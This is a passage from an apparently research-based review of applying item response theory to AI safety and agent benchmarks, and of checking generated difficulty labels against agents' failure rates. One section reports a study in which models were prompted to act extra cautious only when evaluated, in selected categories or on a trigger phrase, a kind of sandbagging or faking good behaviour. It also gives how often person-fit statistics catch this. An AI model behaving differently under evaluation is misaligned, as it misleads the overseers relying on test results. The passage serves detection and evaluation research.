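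Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then asked whether the eight benchmarks measure one thing. They applied factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among scores, to the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

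The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some criteria favoured two factors, and the researchers describe "at least two" as the robust result. The contextual-harm factor rests mainly on two benchmarks that both score responses by searching for set phrases, so it may partly reflect the scoring method. The truthfulness and refusal-strictness factors were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

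The clearest pattern is that models which refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Their correlations with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, the benchmark of harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77. A high θ on HarmBench may therefore mean that a model recognizes harm well, refuses a lot, or both.

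A strict model tends to pass the HarmBench items and fail the OR-Bench-Hard items, while a permissive model does the opposite. If both kinds of item were put on a single "safety" scale, the chance of passing would rise with θ for one kind and fall for the other. So calling an item from either benchmark "hard" makes sense only after saying which behaviour the scale measures. The same applies to a generated suite that mixes tests of restraint with tests of getting work done.

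### Unstable estimates

The two-parameter model has two unknowns per test, and safety benchmarks usually have many more tests than models, which can produce extreme estimates. If every model above a certain ability passes a test and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the discrimination grows, so the estimate has no upper limit. If every model passes a test, its estimated difficulty falls without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 tests before fitting because they had no usable responses or because every model got the same result.

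Researchers can control the remaining extremes with regularization, which pulls estimates toward moderate values unless the data strongly support extreme ones. To check how much this helps, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split the models into two halves and fitted each separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discriminations in one half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Regularization raised the share that remained from 28% to 68% on the AdvBench benchmark and from 38% to 76% on HarmBench.

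Most of the apparent discrimination of the "best" items in the unregularized fits was therefore due to chance. Even with regularization, about a quarter to a third of it disappeared in new models. The checks concern discrimination (a), but a poor estimate of it also distorts the estimate of difficulty (b). Suppose an agent of average ability (θ = 0) passes a test 60% of the time. Then b must be about −4 if a is 0.1, and about −8 if a is 0.05. The two values of a are hard to tell apart, yet one difficulty is twice the other.

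Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found this problem in a large benchmark of exam questions. The estimated discrimination was zero for 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics questions. Ability has no effect on the predicted result for these questions, so no level of ability gives a 50% chance of a correct answer.

### Fit and the ceiling

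Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models for each benchmark. The rank correlation between the models' estimated abilities and their plain safety scores was 0.97 or higher on all six benchmarks. For each item, they also compared the fit's predicted share of models responding safely to the actual share. The typical error ranged from 0.008 to 0.038.

These fits are good, but they are weak evidence that the difficulties would hold for new models, because the fit had two adjustable numbers for every item and was checked against the same responses used to set them. Spagliardi and colleagues say that this comparison checks the fit and doesn't test its predictions on new data. They also warn that the item parameters depend on the group of models tested and aren't fixed properties of the items.

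IRT seems to help most when nearly all models do well. On Anthropic Red Team, a benchmark of 1,000 hostile conversations, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with scores of 0.957 and 0.999 differed by almost five units in estimated ability.

Much of that separation comes from the scale. A score of 0.957 means about 43 unsafe responses in 1,000, and 0.999 means one. The scores differ by only 4.2 percentage points, but the odds of a safe response are about 22 to 1 for one model and 999 to 1 for the other. The ability scale follows the odds, so it spreads out models that a percentage score bunches together. This is useful when failures are rare and the difference between 43 and one matters. But the scale adds no data, and if the safer model had given two unsafe responses in 1,000 instead of one, its odds would have halved.

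### Agents that fail easy tests and pass hard ones

A developer can also use difficulty estimates to identify unusual agents. Under the Rasch model, an agent with an ability of 0 that takes two tests, with difficulties of −2 and 2, has a 78% chance of passing the easy test and failing the hard one, and a 1.4% chance of doing the reverse. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second is about 55 times less likely.

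Person-fit statistics measure how unlikely a whole set of results is for an agent of a given ability. The usual one, l_z, starts from the log-probability of the results:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],

where the sum runs over all the tests, x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the agent's predicted chance of passing. Subtracting the expected value of l and dividing by its standard deviation gives l_z. A strongly negative value means that the agent failed many tests it should have passed, passed many it should have failed, or both.

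Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging. The term usually means deliberately underperforming on a test, but their version is closer to faking good behaviour. The researchers used system prompts to tell models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, which raised the models' measured safety on 196 HarmBench items. Some models were told to do this on every item, and others only in the category of harm where they were weakest or only when a certain phrase appeared.

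The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 10% of ordinary models. The flagged shares come from small groups of 10 or 11 runs for each of three wordings of the prompt:

| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged, by wording of the prompt | Runs flagged overall |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 80–100% | 90% |
| Only when a phrase appeared | 90–100% | 97% |
| On every item | 18–70% | 35% |

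The method misses most of the models that are cautious everywhere, because their results look like those of a genuinely stricter model. To catch them, an auditor needs an earlier estimate of the same model's ability. Comparing that estimate with the current one flagged 84% of these runs. The two methods together flagged 94–97% of runs in all three groups, but using both also gives an ordinary model two chances to trigger a false alarm.

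In routine use, a 10% false-alarm rate would produce about eleven wrong flags for every correct one if one model in a hundred behaved well only on selected items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that prompted models may be easier to catch than models that have learned during training to change their behaviour.

Person-fit statistics depend on good estimates of difficulty. If an auditor used a generator's labels instead, an honest agent that failed hard tests mislabelled "easy" would look suspicious. If many unrelated agents fail the same "easy" tests and pass the same "hard" ones, wrong labels are a more likely explanation than misconduct.

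### How many agents an estimate needs

In human testing, thousands of people may answer each question. A developer of agent tests might have a dozen agents. Under the Rasch model, the standard error of a test's difficulty is roughly

1 / √(N · f(1 − f)),

where N is the number of agents and f is the chance that an agent fails. This is close to a best case, because it assumes that the agents' abilities are similar and already known. With one run per agent, it gives these values:

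| Agents | Standard error if half of runs fail | Standard error if 5% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 1.3 |
| 77 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

In the earlier example with two features, going from 20 to 200 files added 0.4 to the difficulty. Even if half the runs failed, twelve agents would be too few to reliably detect a difference that small between two tests, and 192 would be just about enough. The data contain much less information when failures are rare. If agents fail 1% of the time, there is an 89% chance that none of twelve fails, in which case the difficulty can't be estimated.

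Takayama and Shimizu confirmed in simulations of the two-parameter model, with 100 to 1,000 simulated models, that the error in the items' estimated parameters fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many models. They point out that running the same model again doesn't add a new test-taker. Repeated runs would give a more exact failure rate for each of the twelve agents, but little information about how a thirteenth would behave.

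### Related models and related tests

The number of models also overstates the evidence if the models are similar. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 of the 192 models came from Alibaba's Qwen series, and many of those were versions of one another. In another field, *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports that five models' judgments of software packages carried about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. That figure probably exaggerates how much the models duplicate one another, since models also agree when they are all right.

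Evidence on whether models from the same family fail on the same questions is mixed. Takayama and Shimizu plotted estimated ability against average score for one exam subject, and models derived from Mistral's formed a separate band. This suggests that the families did well on different questions. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates and found that they tended to err on the same items in the same direction. Pairs from the same family did not differ clearly from other pairs in this respect.

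Errors that all models share do little harm to an IRT fit, because it only estimates those items to be hard. Errors that only one model family shares are more of a problem. If a third of the agents in a pool come from a family that never opens side notes, tests with side notes will look hard, but they may be easy for the next family tested.

Tests can also be too similar. IRT assumes that, once an agent's ability is known, its result on one test doesn't help predict its result on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails when items are paraphrases, share a context or reward the same narrow trick. Tests made from one template can have all three problems. An agent that overlooks side notes might fail all 50 folder tests that use one, and IRT would treat these failures as 50 separate pieces of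 evidence about its general carefulness, making the estimates look more precise than they are.

One ability per agent may also be too few. An agent could be good at keeping track of 200 files but bad at noticing warnings, while another has the opposite strengths. Statistical models with several abilities per agent can represent this, but they need more data. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted such a model directly to the items, they had to estimate up to about 25,000 parameters from the responses of only 134 models.

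### From chat prompts to agent runs

Both safety studies used single prompts, most of them requests that a model should refuse or answer. Neither gave models files they could delete or tools they could misuse. Spagliardi and colleagues list agents as future work and say that the assumptions behind IRT look reasonable at least for the one-prompt benchmarks they studied.

These assumptions can fail in more ways when the test is an agent run. The test-taker is a model and its harness, so a developer would need to estimate an ability for each combination. A run also contains many decisions, and a single pass or fail at the end doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

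Researchers have more experience applying IRT to agents' task success, as in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* also includes four suites of agent tasks, with one run per task from each agent. Those studies estimate how hard it is to complete a task. To estimate how hard it is to complete the task safely, a developer needs to fit a second set of difficulties to the results of the safety check.

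## How to test a label against failure rates

A developer with results from several agents can test a difficulty label by checking whether agents fail the tests labelled "hard" more often than other tests. The answer depends on which kind of failure the developer counts, which agents ran the tests and how the developer measures agreement between labels and failure rates.

### A procedure in five steps

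1. Choose the failure to predict. In the folder test, this is either leaving the folder untidy or deleting a protected file. The developer also decides how to count unfinished runs.
2. Run varied agents on every test, several times each.
3. Estimate each test's empirical difficulty. The failure rate is enough if every agent took every test. Otherwise the developer needs an IRT model.
4. Compare the estimates with the labels.
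5. Repeat the comparison on agents left out of the estimate.

The developer should settle the first step before seeing any results. There are two kinds of failure and several ways to measure agreement, so some combination may make the labels look predictive by chance.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* describes a way to choose a varied pool for the second step. The researchers ranked models by overall capability, divided the ranking into roughly equal intervals, and took one model from each, plus a few from the top and bottom. Each model then attempted each question up to 32 times. For a safety test, ranking agents by earlier safety results would make more sense, because a pool chosen for a range of capability might contain only cautious agents.

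Repeated runs are necessary because agents are inconsistent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs per agent on a suite of programming tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Those scores are averages over a whole suite, so the result of a single test is much noisier.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measures this noise with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in single-run scores that reflects real differences and not chance. If that share is r for one run, the average of k runs has a reliability of

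kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With an r of 0.4, for example, five runs give a reliability of 0.77 and six give 0.8.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against removing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, because this changes the behaviour being measured. Suppose an agent makes one decision per test and would delete a protected file 10% of the time in one test and 40% of the time in another. At a temperature of zero it would always take the more likely option, so it would delete nothing in either test and the results would no longer show the difference in difficulty.

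The fourth step needs a measure that depends only on the tests' difficulty. AUC, a common score for predictions, can also reflect differences between agents. It is the chance that a successful run gets a higher predicted score than a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* reports an AUC of 0.715 even when every task was assigned the same difficulty. The AUC was above 0.5 because the prediction also used the agents' abilities, and strong agents succeed more often.

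Rank correlation avoids that problem but can mislead when a developer pools different sets of tests. In the same data, giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced a rank correlation of 0.52 across 17 benchmarks, even though this method can't rank tasks within a benchmark. A label that only separates an easy template from a hard one could seem to predict failures for the same reason. Comparing tests within each benchmark or template as well would address this.

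For the last step, the developer can leave out one agent at a time. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) use this method in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* to study whether a model's uncertainty about a problem predicts how hard the problem is for other models. They calculate difficulty from the other models only, so the model's own mistakes can't create a correlation.

Leaving agents out also provides a standard for judging the label. If difficulties estimated from eleven agents have a rank correlation of 0.6 with the twelfth agent's failure rates, a label that reaches 0.5 is performing well. Leaving out a whole model family is better still, because the pool may otherwise include models closely related to the missing agent. If the developer adjusted the labelling rule after seeing some agents' results, only agents whose results were not used in the adjustment can provide a fair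 test.

### Difficulty controllability

In *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the questions' difficulty labels and the average error rate of 12 models. They call this correlation difficulty controllability and use it to assess test generators, including their own, BenchMaker.

The measure is easy to calculate and works for any kind of label. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini for questions at levels from 1 (the early years of elementary school) to 10 (the best humans or beyond), the requested levels scored only 0.021 on one set of subjects. They then had the same model answer its own questions several times and labeled each question with the share of answers that disagreed with the answer key. That label scored 0.415. But because it comes from a model's results, it mostly shows that one model's errors resemble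 other models' errors, and doesn't show that a designer can set difficulty in advance.

The average error rate also depends on which models are in the pool. Ten of the 12 models have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and the other two are Qwen-Plus and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The pool also includes two versions each of Vicuna and Phoenix. Labels that match this pool's errors may not match a current agent's errors.

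Faulty questions can also make difficulty labels appear to predict failures. Yuan, Feng and colleagues checked 80 of BenchMaker's questions by hand and found three with the wrong answer marked and three with no correct option. On such a question, a model that reasons correctly is marked wrong, which raises the error rate. The question also tends to get a high difficulty label, because the generator's own answers disagree with the key too.

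A single correlation doesn't show whether the label predicts failures for every agent, or how much of the label's disagreement with the error rates comes from noise in those rates.

### Four claims a label might support

"The labels predict failure" can mean any of these:

- On average, agents fail more often at each higher level.
- Each agent fails more often at each higher level.
- When two tests have different labels, the one with the higher label is usually harder.
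- The label improves on a trivial predictor, such as the length of the prompt.

The right way to check difficulty labels depends on how the developer uses them. A developer who reports that an agent is safe "even on hard cases" assumes that the hard cases are harder for that agent. A developer who uses labels to choose which tests to run needs them to rank individual tests by how likely the agent is to fail them. If prompt length predicts failures equally well, the labels are redundant.

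Average failure can rise with the label even when the other claims are all false. This invented example gives the share of runs in which two agents delete a protected file:

| Test | Label | Words in the prompt | Agent A | Agent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | easy | 150 | 8% | 32% | 20% |
| 2 | easy | 170 | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| 3 | medium | 110 | 4% | 16% | 10% |
| 4 | medium | 240 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
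| 5 | hard | 90 | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| 6 | hard | 400 | 96% | 44% | 70% |

Agent B fails less often as the difficulty level rises, with rates of 34% on the easy tests, 28% on the medium ones and 24% on the hard ones. The average failure rate still rises, from 22% to 25% to 39%, so a chart of the average by level would make the labels look sound.

The labels are also useless for ranking individual tests. The test with the higher label has the higher average failure rate in only six of the 12 pairs with different labels, and the rank correlation between label and average failure rate is exactly 0. Test 6 accounts for the high average among the hard tests, while test 5, also labelled "hard", has the lowest failure rate of all. Sorting by word count puts all six tests in the right order, so the labels add nothing to that ranking.

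### How the claims come apart in real data

*Agentick* (2026), a suite of generated decision-making tasks, supports the claims about averages and about each agent. In its check, which used four difficulty levels, all four agents succeeded less often at each successive level. But the check averages over 37 tasks with 25 versions each, so it doesn't show how well the labels rank individual tests.

*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, labeled easy, medium or hard based on the number of reasoning steps. Accuracy fell at each step from easy to hard for only three of 12 models, so the claim that harder labels mean more failures for every agent did not hold. Accuracy on three levels can be ranked in six orders, so even labels unrelated to difficulty would produce this pattern for about two models in 12.

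Labels can also pass this check for each agent and still rank individual tests poorly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the difficulty of the items they were classifying. For six of seven models, the error rate rose with every level of rated difficulty. But the rank correlation between an item's rating and its error rate was only 0.18 to 0.31, partly because the models rated almost everything as easy. In generated tests, large item residuals (differences in difficulty that the labels don't explain) also lower this correlation.

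Correlations between group averages can hide this scatter. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) groups questions by how many models answered them correctly, averages the predicted difficulty in each group, and correlates those averages with the number of models. The correlations reach −0.96, and the negative sign means that predicted difficulty falls as more models succeed. This is good evidence about groups of questions, but the correlation for single questions could be much weaker.

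### Comparing the label with a trivial predictor

Labels often rise with something simpler. A generator that adds constraints to make a test harder also makes the prompt longer, for example. A partial correlation estimates how closely label and failure are related once length is taken into account:

(r_LF − r_LW · r_WF) / √((1 − r_LW²)(1 − r_WF²)),

where L is the label, F the failure rate and W the number of words, and r_LF is the correlation between label and failure rate. Suppose the label correlates with failure at 0.40, length correlates with failure at 0.45, and label and length correlate at 0.85. The partial correlation is then 0.04, so nearly all of the label's apparent value comes from length.

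Length is sometimes too weak a baseline for testing a label. On the 17 agent benchmarks in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, the length of the task description had a rank correlation of only 0.086 with difficulty within each benchmark.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) compared several predictors of difficulty on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. On questions left out of the fit, word count explained 0.6% of the variance in difficulty, nine measures of a question's structure explained 3.3%, and the name of the subject alone explained 13.5%.

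In a generated suite, the template takes the place of the subject. If a test's template predicts failure better than its difficulty label does, a developer could sort the tests by template and ignore the labels. A label should therefore have to improve on predictions based on both length and template.

### The ceiling set by noisy estimates

Even a perfect label would not correlate perfectly with the results, because the results only estimate a test's difficulty. To find out how much the estimates vary, a developer can split the agents into two groups, estimate each test's difficulty separately in each group, and see how well the two sets of estimates agree.

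Bao and colleagues tested eight models on 500 problems from each of two mathematics datasets, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined a problem's difficulty as the share of models that got it wrong. When they split the models into two groups of four, the rank correlation between the two groups' difficulty scores was 0.519 on HARP and 0.849 on E2H-AMC.

To turn this agreement into a ceiling on the label's correlation, suppose each group's estimate is the true difficulty for models of this general kind plus noise, and that the noise is equally large in the two groups but unrelated. If a share r of the variance in each group's estimates comes from true difficulty, the two groups' estimates correlate at r. A label that matched true difficulty exactly would correlate with either group's estimates at √r, which is higher than r because only one side of the comparison contains noise.

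The ceilings are therefore about √0.519 = 0.72 on HARP and √0.849 = 0.92 on E2H-AMC. The formula is for ordinary correlations and holds only roughly for rank correlations. Also, with only four models, each problem can have one of just five error rates, so many problems tie.

The correlation also depends on how the models are split. Eight models can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. Bao and colleagues tried them all and got correlations from 0.371 to 0.528 on HARP, with a median of 0.463. Their main result of 0.519 is near the top of that range. Using the median instead gives a ceiling of 0.68. On E2H-AMC the median was 0.818, which gives a ceiling of 0.90.

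A developer can divide an observed correlation by the ceiling to estimate what it would be without noise. If a label correlated at 0.40 with the estimates from four models, the corrected correlation would be 0.40 / 0.72 = 0.56 on HARP but only 0.40 / 0.92 = 0.43 on E2H-AMC. The division magnifies any chance error in the 0.40, so it makes sense to report both the observed and corrected correlations.

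Using all eight models raises the ceiling. The formula for repeated runs also works for adding models, and it gives eight models a reliability of 0.68 on HARP and 0.92 on E2H-AMC. The ceilings are the square roots of these, 0.83 and 0.96.

Labels with only three levels also leave many tests tied, which limits their rank correlation with exact difficulties. If the three levels are equally common, and every hard test is harder than every medium one and every medium test harder than every easy one, the correlation is only about 0.94.

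With enough models, the noise nearly disappears. Paquin and Jain had answers from 1,000 models, and difficulties estimated from two random halves of those models correlated at 0.992. The correlation would probably be lower for a new model family, because the 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of family and size, and a random split puts closely related models in both halves.

High agreement between groups doesn't prove that the estimates measure the intended difficulty. If a test has a broken verifier, both groups will fail it, and the test will appear hard for both. The ceiling is probably lower for unsafe failures, which are usually rarer than wrong answers.

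### Tests from one template are not independent

A generator can produce 300 folder tests as easily as 30, but a developer learns less than ten times as much from them, because an agent tends to get similar results on tests from the same template.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a correction from survey research to this problem. With n tests in total, m tests per template, and a correlation ρ between results from the same template, the effective number of tests is

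n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Suppose 30 templates produce ten tests each and the correlation within a template is 0.3. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 tests carry about as much information as 300 / 3.7 = 81 independent ones. The margin of error for an average failure rate is about √3.7 = 1.9 times as wide as for 300 independent tests.

More templates help far more than more tests per template:

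| Templates | Tests per template | Total tests | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 81 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 98 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 136 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

With 30 templates and this correlation, the effective number can never exceed 100, however many tests the generator produces.

The effect can be large. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark that asks many questions about each passage. On another reading benchmark, with about three questions per passage, the increase was only 10%. Because the correction varies with the data, a developer should estimate ρ from the results instead of assuming a value.

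One way to account for templates is the bootstrap, which recalculates a result many times on random resamples of the data to see how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole clusters of related items instead of single items. For the folder tests, this would mean resampling whole templates, each with all its tests.

Thirty templates may still be too few for the standard corrections. *GYROval* (2026) gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5% false alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. In simulations with small sets of clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

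The shared templates weaken a test of the labels by an amount that depends on how the generator assigns those labels. If every template has one fixed label, comparing easy and hard tests means comparing different sets of templates. With 30 templates divided evenly among three levels, each level has only ten, and a few unusual templates could produce the whole difference in failure rates.

If the generator instead makes easy, medium and hard versions from every template, the developer can compare versions of the same template. Whatever makes the folder template hard affects all its versions, so it largely cancels out in the comparison. But the label may predict failures well in some templates and badly in others, so a prediction about a new template still rests on only 30 templates, even if the suite contains 3,000 tests.

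## Difficulty labels checked against task success

Research groups that have compared difficulty labels with results have found everything from a steep rise in failures to no relation. All of them measured task failure, and none counted harmful actions.

### Business tasks generated from a constraint program

Difficulty labels worked well on ERP-Bench, the suite of 300 business-software tasks in *Anchor*. Agents do the tasks in Odoo, a program companies use to manage sales, purchasing, stock and production. A typical task is to fill a set of customer orders on time and as cheaply as possible.

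Each task starts as a constraint program, a formal statement of the decisions to make, the rules they must satisfy and the quantity to minimize. Ten people with experience of such business systems helped the researchers define 29 patterns of work. For each task, the generator draws numbers, such as the number of customers and the stock in the warehouse, from the ranges set for one pattern. A solver then either finds a best solution or rejects the draw. The instruction, the starting data and the verifier come from the same solved program, so they are less likely to contradict one another.

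In one easy task, four customers order 32 privacy panels and the warehouse holds 27. The reference solution fills two orders from stock and buys 11 panels from a single supplier for the other two. Harder patterns have more customers, less stock and production to plan. These are the settings of one pattern at each level:

| Setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 4 | 8–10 | 20–32 |
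| Units per customer | 1–11 | 14–25 | 18–31 |
| Stock as a share of demand | 75–92% | 38–52% | 28–42% |
| Production | none | one stage | several parts built in parallel |

Another hard pattern has only 10 to 12 customers, but a production line breaks down and the agent has to repair the plan. Each task gets its pattern's label, which makes 50 tasks easy, 166 medium and 84 hard.

The researchers tested models through three interfaces. Coding agents wrote scripts that exchanged data with Odoo directly. Browser agents used its web pages through a text description of each page, and computer-use agents looked at screenshots and controlled a mouse and keyboard. Each agent made five attempts at every task. The measure, pass@5, is the share of tasks that an agent passed at least once:

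| Interface | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70.5% | 65.7% | 22.3% |
| Browser | 46.5% | 21.5% | 7.7% |
| Computer use | 56.0% | 28.0% | 9.5% |

*Anchor* gives the easy and hard rates, and the medium rates follow from those and the overall rates. The computer-use row covers only two models because the researchers stopped testing two others early, after those models failed every task they tried.

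Pass rates fall as labeled difficulty rises for all three interfaces, but the size of the drop between levels differs. Coding agents passed medium tasks almost as often as easy ones, and with only 50 easy tasks, the five-point gap could be chance. Browser agents' pass rate fell by more than half from easy to medium. This may be because a script can create ten orders as easily as four, while a browser agent has to fill in each form. A developer who used only coding agents could reasonably merge the easy and medium levels.

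### Which settings predicted failure

Measures of scale and structure had the strongest rank correlations with failure. These included the number of workstations, manufacturing orders, purchase orders, suppliers and component lines, and the number of variables and constraints in the solver's problem. All of them are available before any agent runs. Tasks were slightly easier when the system already contained more sales orders (a correlation of 0.107 with pass rates), because those orders leave the agent less to do.

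The number of layers in a product (parts made from other parts) and the ratio of stock to demand both had correlations near zero. The researchers explain that the generator kept the number of layers within a narrow range and evened out the pressure on stock across difficulty levels. The second explanation fits poorly with the settings above, where stock covers most of the demand in the easy pattern and less than half in the hard one. A feature that hardly varies within a suite can't correlate with anything there, even if it matters a lot to agents.

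Most failures came from breaking an explicit rule, for example by scheduling production before the parts could arrive. Poor trade-offs were rarely the cause. When agents met every constraint, their solutions scored 93.4 out of 100 on average for closeness to the best possible one.

*Anchor* doesn't report how well the label ranks individual tasks. It also uses few patterns. Judging by the task counts, the 50 easy tasks come from only six patterns, none of which involves production. The easy and hard tasks therefore differ in the kind of work as well as the amount.

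### Labels on terminal tasks

Labels did much worse on tasks for agents that work through a command line. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, audited 734 tasks from six datasets. Programs or language models had generated the tasks in four of them, and people had written or reviewed those in the other two. The researchers also compared difficulty labels with pass rates for every task that had published results, including tasks outside the audit:

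| Dataset | Origin of the label | Origin of the pass rates | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMax, SETA and RST | set during generation | one or two models each | −0.07 to −0.11 |
| TerminalWorld-Verified | stored in the task files | eight models | about 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | the task's human author | 15 leaderboard submissions | −0.46 |

A negative correlation means models passed less often at higher difficulty levels, so a good label would have a correlation close to −1. The fourth generated dataset, FACET, labels every task "medium", so its labels can't rank the tasks by difficulty.

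Noise probably explains part of the gap between the correlations of 0.46 and 0.10, because pass rates from one or two models are noisier than those from 15 submissions. But it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because it would have to make up about 95% of the variance in the pass rates.

Huang and colleagues point out that labels set during generation record only the requested difficulty. RST extends an existing task over several rounds, but its label gives the difficulty of the original task, not the extended one.

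In the generated datasets, average pass rates fell mainly at the hardest level, which held few tasks. The model passed only one of the 59 tasks with published results at TMax's hardest level. A developer could use the hardest label to find extremely hard tasks, but the labels would help little in ranking the rest.

### Work and depth

Huang and colleagues propose two other measures of a task. Work is the number of operations it requires, which they estimate by counting the lines of the reference solution. Depth is the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent must read the output of one turn before choosing its commands for the next. An agent can send a batch of commands in one turn.

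In the folder test, going from 20 files to 200 adds work but little depth, since one script can loop over all of them. A note that lists the protected files adds depth, because the agent has to read it before it can safely choose what to delete.

To measure depth, the researchers told the agent how many turns it had and stopped it at that limit. They used limits of 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 turns. A task's measured depth is the lowest limit at which either of two models passed. The models had to be good at combining commands, because a model that took independent steps one at a time would make a shallow task look deep.

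Most generated tasks were shallow. Of the 296 that the main model could solve, 94% needed no more than three turns. In TMax and SETA, nearly nine in ten needed just one, so an agent could pass them without reading any output. The usual measure of a task's length is the number of turns an agent takes when it has no tight limit, which doesn't show how few turns the task needs. TMax's developers report an average of 16.3 turns, but the median depth of its solved tasks is 1.

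Depth also predicted failure. On 105 solved tasks from the two human-curated datasets, its partial rank correlation with other models' pass rates, controlling for work, was −0.31, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone it was −0.49. The ordinary turn count added no clear predictive value beyond depth (0.06, 95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.26). Tasks high in both work and depth were clearly harder than the rest, while being high in only one made little difference.

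On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the authors' ratings reached −0.46, about as strong as the figure for depth, so these results don't show that depth outperforms a good human rating. The two figures cover different sets of tasks, however, and only one controls for work. The authors seem to have noticed depth themselves, since nine of the 11 sampled tasks they rated hard needed at least two turns, compared with eight of the 28 they rated easy or medium.

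The researchers also didn't test depth against pass rates on the generated datasets, where the difficulty labels failed to predict them. Depth could hardly have ranked those tasks well, since nearly all of them have a depth between 1 and 3.

Measured depth comes from running agents, so it isn't a label in the usual sense either. If an agent fails by bad luck at a limit that was high enough, the task gets a greater depth, and this alone could make depth correlate with failure. Huang and colleagues checked this by keeping only tasks that the main model passed in both of its unlimited runs. The correlation became stronger, at −0.43 on the human-curated tasks, so bad luck probably doesn't explain it.

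### Human labels on exam-style questions

Difficulty labels assigned by people have a mixed record of predicting accuracy on questions with a single answer. A specialist labeled 406 questions about Indian financial regulation as easy if they required one step, medium if they required several clauses or a calculation, and hard if they required several documents or complex arithmetic. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of 12 models.

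Question type predicted which questions models would miss much better than the difficulty labels did. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* reports average accuracy of 91.5% for spotting contradictions between two texts, 84.0% for interpreting rules, 77.8% for questions about dates and 67.2% for calculations. This order was largely the same across models, with a Kendall's W of 0.853.

However, the test could easily have missed a modest real decline in accuracy, because there were only 64 hard questions and a model's accuracy on them has a standard error of about five percentage points. All 12 models also got the same result on 148 questions, nearly always a correct one, so no label can rank those questions by difficulty.

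The scoring rule also complicates the results, because it compared each answer with a reference text and sometimes rejected correct answers written in a different form. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the steepest decline, from 83.1% on easy questions to 68.8% on hard ones. But its overall accuracy was 76.1% under that rule and 94.8% when another model judged the answers, so some of its hard-question answers marked wrong may have been correct but written in a different form.

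Noise is much less of a concern in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which fitted the Rasch model to published results from thousands of models and compared the estimated difficulties with human measures. On ARC, a set of school science questions with results from 5,611 models, the human measures were school grade, experts' ratings from 1 to 3 and two scales of the thinking required. All of these correlated only weakly with difficulty for models. On MMLU-Pro, which has exam questions in many subjects and results from 4,359 models, most human measures had no correlation with difficulty for models or a negative one.

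With so many models, the estimates should be precise. They also carried over to a model family left out of the fit, whose accuracy fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose. The questions therefore differed consistently in difficulty, but the human measures mostly did not reflect those differences.

Simple counts were unreliable too. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH. Answer length correlated with difficulty at 0.56 on MATH but at −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. A rule for labelling tests that works in one suite may therefore not work in another.

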